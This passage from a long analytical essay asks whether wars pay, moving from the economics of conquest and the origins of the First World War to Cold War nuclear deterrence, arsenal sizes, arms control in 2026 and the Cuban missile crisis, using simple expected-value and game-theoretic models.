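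By these totals, even the winners came out behind. That is stronger evidence for Bloch than Germany's ruin, which doesn't by itself show that attacking was a mistake, since a reasonable gamble can fail. Even a victorious attacker could have expected to end up worse off from a war like this one. The totals don't prove that every participant chose badly, though. Germany invaded Belgium and France, whose alternative to fighting was defeat, so a war that left them far poorer than in 1913 may still have been their better option.

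### Whether conquest can pay

Angell's claim that there is nothing to win is harder to defend. In *The Economics of War and Conquest*, Jones (1915) thought Angell's argument was sufficient but that he had obscured it by overstating it. Jones wrote that a war of conquest could bring some economic gain, but that the expected gain was worth considerably less than the money the war would cost. In the condition's terms, G is above zero, but pG is still smaller than c.

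In the Second World War, Germany avoided Angell's choice between looting a conquered country and leaving its wealth alone by, in effect, taxing France. It left most French owners in charge of their firms and charged the French government for the occupation, at first 400 million francs a day, then spent the money on French goods.

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied this occupation and others, including Japan's in East Asia and the Soviet Union's in Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless occupier can profit from an industrial society. Such societies produce far more than their people need to survive, so there is more to take. Their factories, railways and official records make them easier to supervise, and most people cooperate when resistance is dangerous and seems hopeless. On his account, an occupier unwilling to use much force will get less.

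Liberman's evidence concerns what an occupier can extract after winning. It rebuts Angell but not Jones's objection, because Germany's profits from France fell far short of the cost of the war it went on to fight.

Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that the gains from conquest have since shrunk. Multinational companies now spread the making of a single product over many countries, so a conqueror would capture only some of the stages. The most valuable industries also depend on foreign investment and skilled workers, and an occupation would drive both away. Brooks limits this claim to the most advanced economies. An invader can still extract a country's oil or ore. If he is right, Angell's argument describes the rich countries of the early twenty-first century better than those of 1910, when trade and finance crossed borders but most factories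 did not depend on plants abroad.

Mann's survey of wars since ancient Rome suggests that whether a war benefits the attacker depends more on the victim than on the period. He finds that most European rulers who started wars between 1400 and 1940 lost them, and that the wars that did benefit the attacker were mainly conquests of much weaker peoples, a kind of war Bloch had left out.

### Why governments fought anyway

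Stead objected that nations don't always count the cost before going to war. Bloch agreed, and said they would very seldom fight if they did. He gave the American Civil War as an example, saying it cost £1 billion when buying every slave's freedom at £200 a head would have cost £160 million. In fact the United States had nearly four million slaves, so the price would have been about £800 million, which is still less than his figure for the war. This is Fearon's puzzle of why states miss a settlement that would leave both sides better off, and his explanations can be tested against 1914.

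The crisis began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with Germany's backing, declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia supported Serbia, and France supported Russia. By 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain. Historians have disputed the causes ever since, and 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived.

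**Belief in a short war.** For decades the standard explanation of the war was that leaders on all sides expected to win quickly. Mann still holds that most rulers were confident of winning and thought their economies could not support a long war. That would be the overconfidence Fearon describes.

The evidence now suggests that Germany's military leaders feared a long war. Alfred von Schlieffen planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia, but his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, came to expect a long war, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, points out that Moltke chose not to invade the Netherlands so that Germany could keep importing supplies through a neutral country. This would have made little sense for a campaign of a few weeks. Britain ordered warships that could not enter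 service before mid-1915. Morgan-Owen concludes that military leaders everywhere feared a long and costly war, and planned fast offensives in the hope of avoiding one.

*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate among four scholars, however, includes evidence that French military leaders did expect a short war and were sure of winning it. General Castelnau, the army's second-ranking officer, wrote on 30 July that there would never be a better occasion strategically. Overconfidence therefore explains the French general staff better than it explains Moltke, who had written two days earlier of a war that would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe".

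**Fear of Russia.** Moltke had nevertheless pressed for war. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign secretary that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. Russia was rebuilding its army and railways. This created a commitment problem, because even a friendly Russian government could not have bound its successors to leave Germany alone once that work was complete. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, later admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive.

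Powell works out how large such a shift has to be before fighting is rational. Let w be the share of the disputed prize that a war would destroy, and let s be the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning is about to grow. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it does better to fight now when

s(1 − w) > w.

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to justify an attack. If it destroys a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points. Once it destroys half, no shift is large enough, because the chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points. If German leaders had taken Bloch's forecast literally, fear of Russia would not have been a good reason to attack.

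German leaders may not have thought they were choosing that war. Most historians now believe that, at least early in the crisis, they thought Austria-Hungary could fight Serbia without Russia joining in. In the condition's terms, they thought the chance of catastrophe was modest if they acted (q) and high and rising if they held back (r), so even a terrible D gave them little reason to hold back.

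Scholars disagree about how far to credit this fear. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany had set out to start a European war to become a world power. Trachtenberg thinks Fischer claimed more than his documents show, and finds similar thinking on the other side. On 6 August 1914, for example, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, privately feared that an American offer to mediate might succeed, because a peace then would leave Germany as strong as ever. Dale Copeland replies that the similarity is superficial, because France and Russia preferred the existing order to war and Germany did not. Stephen Schuker objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Robert Jervis thinks the German fear was not unreasonable. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war.

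Schuker's objection is serious, but it concerns whether the fear was justified. Although Bethmann had a reputation to protect when he made his admission in 1918, it is good evidence that the fear influenced the decision.

Germany's plan depended on beating France while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time to do so. The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result a "war by timetable". Powell's formula also covers this case if s is redefined as the gap between a state's chance of winning when it strikes first and its chance when its enemy does. Bethmann told Prussian ministers on 30 July that control had been lost and the stone had started rolling.

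Lieber, in *The New History of World War I*, rejects this account. He argues that German leaders wanted to dominate the continent, knew the war would probably be long and bloody, and neither lost control of events nor attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. Copeland thinks the order of the mobilisations distracts from what each government preferred. Trachtenberg doubts the timetable theory because hardly anyone had worked on the terms of a settlement until the last days, and only the danger of war gave governments a reason to compromise. The timetables probably shortened the time for talking at the end, but they can't explain why the governments had used the previous weeks so badly.

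Fearon set aside wars that harm a country but benefit its leaders. Powell models such a war with a ruling group that gets nine-tenths of the state's resources while in office and one-tenth when out of office. Suppose the group has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a 90 per cent chance of staying in power if it wins, and an even chance of staying in power if there is peace. If war destroys less than about 28 per cent of the prize, no settlement suits both the group and the rival state, even though both countries as a whole would gain from one.

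The historian Stig Förster thinks something of this kind moved Germany's generals, whose high standing rested on their claim that they could deliver victory. It fits the chancellor, Bethmann, badly, because in June 1914 he predicted that a world war would strengthen the Social Democrats and might bring down some thrones. Morgan-Owen adds that civilian politicians made the final decisions in Germany, Britain and France, and that many did so in despair.

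Angell had warned that "men's belief about facts" shapes their conduct, and he expected better beliefs to bring peace. Bethmann and Moltke already believed a great war would be a disaster. They accepted the risk because they thought holding back would leave Germany facing a worse war later, so their belief did not prevent a self-defeating war.

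## The United States and the Soviet Union, and the making of unwinnable war

Bethmann and Moltke feared a ruinous war in 1914, but they could still hope to win it. Roughly twenty years after Hiroshima, nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union had become ruinous even for a side that carried out a successful first strike. This depended both on how much each side's weapons could destroy and on whether they could survive an attack.

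### From monopoly to mutual ruin

People who quote the argument that armed forces must now avert wars tend to leave out its qualification. *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) argues that an aggressor would hold back only if it feared retaliation, and that a bomb one side could use without that fear would "clearly encourage aggression". Retaliation didn't have to be certain, since a good chance of it, or even a belief that there was a good chance, would be enough. In the condition pG − c > (q − r)D, Brodie's concern was q, the chance that attacking brings on the catastrophe. In 1946, q was close to zero for the only country that had the bomb.

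The United States nevertheless did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack. It had nine bombs in 1946 and about 170 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee concluded that the Soviet Union would not surrender and that its army could still overrun Western Europe. The United States faced almost no risk of nuclear catastrophe, yet pG − c looked poor because it would have had to fight a long and expensive war for a prize few Americans wanted.

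Alain Enthoven, an economist who later ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, recalled that American strategy in the 1950s rested on the perception that the United States was overwhelmingly superior in nuclear weapons and the Soviet bloc on land. Soviet technology soon reduced the value of the American nuclear lead. The first American hydrogen device, in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. An air defence against such weapons has to stop nearly every bomber, because a single one can destroy a city. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America in about half an hour, and no country had a defence against it.

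Both countries still needed weapons that would survive a first strike, an attack meant to destroy their nuclear forces before they could use them. Such weapons would give them second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force afterward. The United States put missiles on submarines, which an enemy could hardly find, and began patrols in 1960.

The Soviet force took longer to become safe from attack. *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft memorandum from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson, listed 224 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers against 854 American ones. 146 of the Soviet launchers had no protection against blast. Soviet missile submarines had only recently begun regular ocean patrols, and the Soviet air force could send little more than 100 heavy bombers to American targets and back.

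A first strike should have had its best chance of working around then, but American officials had already concluded that it would fail. When President Kennedy asked in September 1963 whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first, General Leon Johnson, who directed the government's secret studies of nuclear war, said they would. McNamara's 1965 memorandum put the likely American dead at tens of millions at least, because the Soviet Union could always add weapons more cheaply than the United States could add protection.

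Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, date the secure Soviet second strike to the early 1970s. In 1963 an American president already had to expect that enough Soviet weapons would survive a U.S. first strike to ruin the United States, but a decade later no plausible attack could have prevented such retaliation. The later condition, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, is called mutual assured destruction.

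### How much destruction was enough

McNamara wanted a limit on what the armed services could ask for. Air force officers were proposing from 2,400 to 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, William Kaufmann, one of his advisers, remembers him repeatedly asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

McNamara adopted a standard he called assured destruction, the ability to absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. He first set this at killing 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of its industry, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011). Later he lowered it to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

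In a passage reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described these percentages as a "judgment" that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Nobody derived them from evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. Enthoven and Smith's damage estimates show why McNamara stopped about where he did.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
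|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

Two hundred warheads met the lower standard. Doubling the number to 400 would have destroyed another 4 per cent of industry, and doubling it again only 1 per cent more. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* records that McNamara settled on 400 "equivalent megatons" in 1964. The unit adjusts for the force that large bombs waste, since the area a bomb flattens grows only with the two-thirds power of its yield. A 10-megaton bomb therefore counts as about 4.6 equivalent megatons, while a hundred 100-kiloton warheads, with the same total yield, count as about 21.

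The estimates were probably too low. They seem to leave out fallout and the effect of a wrecked economy on the survivors, as Feiveson and colleagues point out, and McNamara's analysts did not know about soot and crop failure. Feiveson and colleagues estimate that about 50 equivalent megatons would have destroyed half the Soviet Union's urban area.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought the percentages belonged to an unreal world. He wrote that a leader would regard a single hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as the result of a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history".

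The threat of losing ten cities, Bundy's figure, is enough to deter an attack if retaliation is certain, but if the chance of retaliation is only one in a hundred, no country has enough cities to make up for it. The damage D had nearly stopped growing by 400 megatons, so further warheads could add to deterrence only by making retaliation more likely.

### Far beyond the yardstick

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and by later estimates the Soviet one reached about 40,000 in 1986. Feiveson and colleagues, working from public sources in 1985, had put the Soviet total at 19,701, so well-informed outsiders could be wrong by a factor of two. They proposed 2,000 warheads of 100 kilotons for each side, or about McNamara's 400 equivalent megatons. In 1957, Admiral Arleigh Burke thought 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union.

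Part of the excess came from aiming at weapons as well as cities. Leitenberg (2026) notes that the set of cities to target is nearly constant, so the number of warheads needed to cover them is easy to work out. But the number of military targets could keep growing, because every missile silo one side dug gave the other another target. While the navy was making the case for 232 warheads, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had listed 645 Soviet airfields to hit. McNamara dropped the idea of planning mainly to limit damage to America partly because it had no natural stopping point.

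Europe was another reason, because the Western alliance planned to use nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion if its armies failed. An American president might then have to sacrifice New York to save Hamburg, and few people could be sure he would. The Pentagon kept looking for smaller, more usable weapons that would make the threat more credible, and deployed thousands of them in Europe. This was an attempt to raise q, but Feiveson and colleagues doubt that it achieved much, since the result still depended on who was more willing to risk a nuclear war.

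In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara held that security meant assuming "a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. His 1965 memorandum recommended work on a new submarine missile partly in case the Soviet Union built both accurate multiple warheads and a missile defence, which he did not think likely. When both sides plan this way, each side's precautions add to the worst case the other must plan for.

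Politics also influenced the number of missiles. Bundy wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would accept that number as large enough, and that McNamara could not have shown that strategy required it.

Finally, both sides hoped to escape the stalemate. Feiveson and colleagues calculated that a first strike by either country in 1985 could have destroyed no more than about half of the other's long-range arsenal, assuming that the attacker aimed two warheads at each silo and destroyed 80 per cent of the targeted missiles, and that both sides were on alert with their submarines at sea. To begin to escape the threat, the attacker would have needed to cut that arsenal a hundredfold.

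Warhead counts can be misleading, however. According to the Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, the American stockpile shrank by 30 per cent between 1967 and 1983, and its total explosive force fell by 75 per cent between 1960 and 1983. The main cause was better accuracy, which allowed smaller warheads to destroy the same targets. A smaller, more accurate arsenal does less harm to bystanders, but it is also better at destroying the other side's missiles in their silos.

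### Why more weapons need not mean more peace

Two economic models show how larger arsenals can fail to improve safety, because more destruction does not always make war less attractive.

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two sides that repeatedly choose between peace and attack. Lasting peace is worth V to each. A side that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets F and the neighbour gets S. If both attack at once, each gets W. Striking first always helps, so F > W > S. When both sides add weapons, war destroys more, and F, W and S all fall.

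If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, neither has to fear a surprise, and peace can last as long as F is no greater than V. Weapons lower F, so more weapons always make peace easier to keep.

Now suppose each side has its own slightly different reading of what peace is worth, and can't see the other's. It then has to allow for the chance that the other will attack. The result for two equally armed sides comes down to a simple test, in which each side treats the other as equally likely to attack or to stay peaceful. Staying peaceful is then worth (V + S)/2 on average, and attacking is worth (F + W)/2. Peace survives only if

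F + W − S < V.

F − V measures the predatory motive, attacking to gain something. W − S is the loss a side avoids by not being caught unprepared, so it measures the preemptive motive, attacking for fear of being attacked first. Weapons can weaken the predatory motive while strengthening the preemptive one, as in this example with V set at 100.

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | F + W − S | Peace with shared information | Peace when each side is unsure |
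|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 80 | 60 | 50 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| More | 75 | 50 | 15 | 110 | Yes | No |
| Overwhelming | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Attacking a peaceful neighbour yields less with more weapons than with few (75 instead of 80). Peace still fails, because the loss from being caught by surprise rises from 10 to 35. With overwhelming weapons, everyone loses nearly everything no matter who starts, so there is little reason to attack first.

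Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that guns may destabilise where nuclear weapons deter. But their conclusion about very large stocks assumes that striking first hardly matters once the stocks are big enough. Large bombs alone don't make that true. In the 1950s both air forces kept their bombers on known airfields, and a side that waited could have lost most of them, so there was still a motive to strike first even after the hydrogen bomb. Submarines and hardened silos did much more than larger bombs to remove that motive. Even in 1985 the people designing the American command system thought it could withstand a few hundred warheads at best, which left some reason to launch early.

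In the model, a large imbalance can also calm both sides, a result that fits the 1950s. The stronger side has little to fear from waiting, and the weaker side has little to gain from striking first. This holds only if the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make an attack on it unprofitable.

Uncertain rivals in that model fight out of fear, but *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) describes rivals who can end up fighting because they are not afraid enough. Each of two rivals may irreversibly seize part of a disputed territory. If only one does, the other must concede or fight, and if both do, they fight. As in Fearon's model, greater losses from war make seizing territory more tempting, and here both sides may try it at once. The probability of war can therefore rise as those losses grow, before it falls.

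In a simplified version of their game, two equally strong sides each hold half of a territory worth 1. Each side knows privately what a grab would cost it in money and reputation, and any cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. War happens when both sides make a grab. If war would inflict losses of 0.1 on each side, a rival will give up 0.1 of the territory to avoid it. Each side then makes a grab about 9 per cent of the time, and the chance of war is about 0.8 per cent. If the losses would be 0.5, a rival will give up its whole half, each side makes a grab a third of the time, and the chance of war is 11 per cent.

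Beyond that point a rival has nothing more to concede, and extra destructive power only makes a collision worse. If the loss from war would be 4, the chance of war falls back to 1 per cent, about as low as when war did little damage, but the expected loss is nearly fifty times larger.

Baliga and Sjöström see the Cold War as a series of contests like this, and cite Berlin as an example. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told an American visitor that the city wasn't worth a war to the Soviet Union either, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". Cuba in 1962 was the most dangerous of these contests.

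### Did the bomb keep the peace?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons discourage war because leaders can easily foresee the damage. He thought leaders blunder into conventional wars because they can't easily predict how the fighting will go, but they don't need fine calculations to see what a few warheads would do to their cities. He thought small arsenals were enough, and he welcomed the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

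Robert Jervis took a similar view in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In earlier wars, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could reach the enemy's cities. Missiles can strike cities directly, so a country can win every battle and still lose its population. Jervis therefore predicted that the superpowers would not fight each other, would seldom come close to it, and would gain little political advantage from a lead in warheads.

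The record fits his prediction about war well. American and Soviet forces came closest to open fighting over Korea, where Soviet pilots fought American ones and both governments kept it secret.

Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the bomb was not needed to deter war. His argument applies above all to the Soviet Union, which had lost more than 20 million people in the last world war. Brodie had already answered it in 1946. "Even without it the conditions of modern war should have been a sufficient deterrent," he wrote of the bomb, but those conditions had failed to deter war. Moltke, for example, pressed for a war that he expected to ruin Europe for decades. Jervis added that in a conventional war each side can always hope to win quickly and with few losses.

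The length of the peace after 1945 is much weaker evidence that nuclear weapons prevented war than people suppose. The great powers fought two world wars between 1815 and 1945, an average of one every 65 years. If such wars broke out at random at that rate, the chance of having none in the 46 years from 1945 to 1991 would be e^(−46/65), or about 49 per cent, even without nuclear weapons. Smaller wars between great powers were more common before 1945, so their absence afterwards would be stronger evidence, but American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea.

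The years of American nuclear monopoly also favour Mueller a little, since the United States held back when it had almost no nuclear retaliation to fear. Leaders' private statements are better evidence that the bomb discouraged war. When Kennedy asked about striking first, the answer he got was about American losses from surviving Soviet weapons, which is the reason for restraint that Waltz and Jervis would expect.

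In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press ask why both sides kept spending so much on trying to win if victory was plainly impossible. Jervis thought American planners were being illogical. Lieber and Press argue that the planners understood their position, because a stalemate is hard to build and rivals can undo it. In their view, a sensible government therefore keeps working to escape the other side's retaliation and to protect its own ability to retaliate.

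Their technical evidence is that warheads have become more accurate. In a 2017 article they calculated that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent. If warheads fail independently, two aimed at the same silo would both fail to destroy it only 4 per cent of the time. An attack on 300 silos with two warheads each would then leave about 12 missiles, far fewer than Feiveson and colleagues expected in 1985.

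Twelve missiles could still destroy more than Bundy's ten cities, not counting submarines at sea and missiles on trucks. Lieber and Press explain well why the arms race went on, and they give a good reason not to treat the stalemate as permanent. But they don't show that either superpower could ever have attacked the other and come out ahead after the 1960s. In terms of the model, governments spent heavily hoping to raise F, and as far as anyone can tell they never got it above V.

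### The competition in 2026

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. They also mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. When the six months ended in August, the two sides were not talking about it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

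The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on missiles at high alert. But dismantling is slowing while new deployments speed up, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the Russian stockpile at about 4,400, while the American commander responsible for nuclear forces gave Congress a figure of 4,600 in March.

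China's arsenal is growing fastest. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 warheads, while Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the Russian or the American stockpile. Many people in Washington see the buildup as a sprint for parity, but Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, concludes from Chinese sources that China is applying an old strategy to a new adversary. On his account, Chinese leaders have sized their force since the 1960s according to whom they saw as the main adversary.

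Missile defence gives that reading some support. The American system, Golden Dome, will cost an estimated $1.2 trillion. Suppose a first strike destroys 90 per cent of a country's warheads and a defence stops 90 per cent of the rest (both figures are invented, and generous to the attacker). Three warheads would get through from a force of 300, and ten from a force of 1,000. A country that wants to be sure of hitting Bundy's ten cities therefore has a reason to expand from 300 warheads to 1,000, even if it has no ambition to win a nuclear war.

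McNamara already thought in 1965 that a defence against a small Chinese force was feasible, but that one against the Soviet Union would lose the spending race. Baliga and Sjöström add that a defence makes its owner harder to coerce, since a side with less to fear will concede less. This makes defences attractive in a contest of nerve, and in their model it leads to overinvestment.

In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) notes with some scorn that the line goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. All three governments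 can believe that nuclear war must never be fought and still keep building weapons, if each worries that another might one day find a way to win.

### What the rivalry still produced

The superpowers fought through other countries instead. Morris counts about ten million dead in these proxy wars, in which each side armed the other's enemies or fought the other's allies. About 37,000 Americans died in Korea and 58,000 in Vietnam, and about 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan. Together these deaths are roughly 1 per cent of Morris's total. The condition counts only the attacker's own losses, so a proxy war could stay well below the threshold for a superpower and still destroy much of the country where it was fought. This could be true even of a war the superpower failed to win, as the Americans did in Vietnam and the Soviets did in Afghanistan.

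It is harder to credit the contest over living standards with much progress. In 1961 Khrushchev's party promised to pass the United States in output per head by 1970. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per head was 30 per cent of the American level in 1950, 36 per cent in 1973 and 30 per cent again in 1990. Output per head grew about 2.4-fold in both countries over those forty years. In Japan, which spent about 1 per cent of its income on defence for much of that time, it grew almost tenfold from a lower starting level than the Soviet Union's. Catching up is easier than leading, so this does not prove that rivalry held the superpowers back, but Japan clearly did not need an arms race to raise its living standards.

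Military research has a better claim. Minuteman missiles needed small, light computers, and the Pentagon bought integrated circuits when hardly anyone else could afford them. According to John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry, the military bought every integrated circuit made in the United States in 1962, at an average price of $50 each. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and the military share to 37 per cent, because civilian firms had become the main customers.

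In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence budgets across rich countries to show that a 10 per cent rise in publicly funded research led firms to raise their own research spending by 4 to 5 per cent, so military funding added to private research instead of displacing it. In *Moonshot*, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that counties and industries that worked for NASA during the space race produced more and employed more people, but the gains were about the same size as those from other kinds of government spending.

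The price of the weapons has to be weighed against these benefits. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996. More than half went to the bombers, missiles and submarines meant to carry them.

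## The Cuban missile crisis, and taking risks when war would ruin both sides

By the early 1960s, an American president had to expect that a nuclear war would ruin his country even if it struck first. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev still ran a serious risk of nuclear war for thirteen days, and each got something he wanted.

### Thirteen days in October

In July 1962 Khrushchev secretly agreed with Fidel Castro, Cuba's revolutionary leader, to put nuclear missiles on the island. He wanted to deter an American invasion, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. The United States had already backed one failed attempt to overthrow Castro, at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and Kennedy's government was planning another campaign against him. The Soviet Union also had few weapons that could reach American cities, and the missiles in Cuba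 would have given it more.

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the unfinished launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, all wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. Kennedy instead ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade legally assumed a state of war. Khrushchev would now have to start any fight by forcing his ships through, whereas over Berlin the Americans would have had to start it by crossing a frontier.

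Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the launch sites continued. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he added a demand that the Americans take their Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and ignored the second message. That night his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would also be removed, within "four or five months" according to the Wilson Center. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles on 28 October.

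Two days later he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, "I am of the opinion that we won", because the Americans had promised not to attack Cuba. The Pentagon decided that American readiness to use force had made Moscow back down. But its analysts did not know about the deal over Turkey, which the few officials involved kept secret for almost three decades, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Washington's main lesson from the crisis therefore left out half of the bargain. Castro, whom nobody had consulted, was furious, though the British ambassador in Havana thought it "better to be humiliated than to be wiped out".

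### Where control slipped

By 27 October both leaders were looking for a way out. That day Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, had told Moscow that he would use his anti-aircraft weapons if American planes struck his forces, and his superiors had approved. But the U-2 was only taking photographs. According to HistoryNet, two of Pliyev's deputies had tracked it for more than an hour and could not reach Pliyev, who was ill, so they decided without him to shoot it down.

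Documents from the time support this story. The Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), reported to Khrushchev that the troops had fired to stop the Americans getting photographs. In his *Telegram from TROSTNIK* (1962), sent under that code name, he criticised Pliyev for being "too hasty". Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to bomb the launcher responsible if a plane was shot down, but Kennedy chose to wait.

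On the same day another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East, where Soviet fighters chased it. The Air Force did not tell Kennedy and McNamara for an hour and a quarter, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2008). A map in the American archives traces the plane's route, so the flight is well established. It is harder to say how close the flight came to starting a war, though Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

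The most famous incident, involving the Soviet submarine B-59, has the weakest evidence. B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, but the American crews hunting it did not know this. They dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, and recorded doing so in their deck logs. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and equipment failures aboard the Soviet submarines. When B-59 came up that night to charge its batteries, American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired cannon past it.

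The account of what happened next comes mostly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. He said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order for the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

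The popular version of the Arkhipov story dates from a 2002 conference, where the National Security Archive's director said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Arkhipov never claimed this. In his only known public account, from 1997, he said the captain, blinded by searchlights, could have dived and believed himself at war, but he did not mention any order to prepare the torpedo. Vadim Orlov, the radio intercept officer who first made the incident public, did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. The submarine commanders' own report, drafted in December 1962, does not mention the incident. The National Security Archive (2022) suggests they meant to keep it secret, but they may instead have left it out because they thought it minor.

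The Americans certainly harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing it had a nuclear weapon. The claim that its captain nearly fired depends on memories recorded more than thirty years later. Nobody can show that a nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer would have led to missile attacks on cities, though the danger would have been enormous.

Kennedy's advisers also underestimated the risk of the invasion they were preparing. Soviet nuclear warheads arrived in Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). The warheads included nearly 100 tactical weapons, meant for battlefield use. In the condition pG − c > (q − r)D, the advisers' value of q for the invasion was far too low.

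### How a suicidal threat can work

If Kennedy had simply threatened to destroy the Soviet Union unless the missiles left Cuba, Khrushchev could have replied that Kennedy would never do it, because Soviet retaliation would kill millions of Americans. A threat that nobody would choose to carry out should have no effect.

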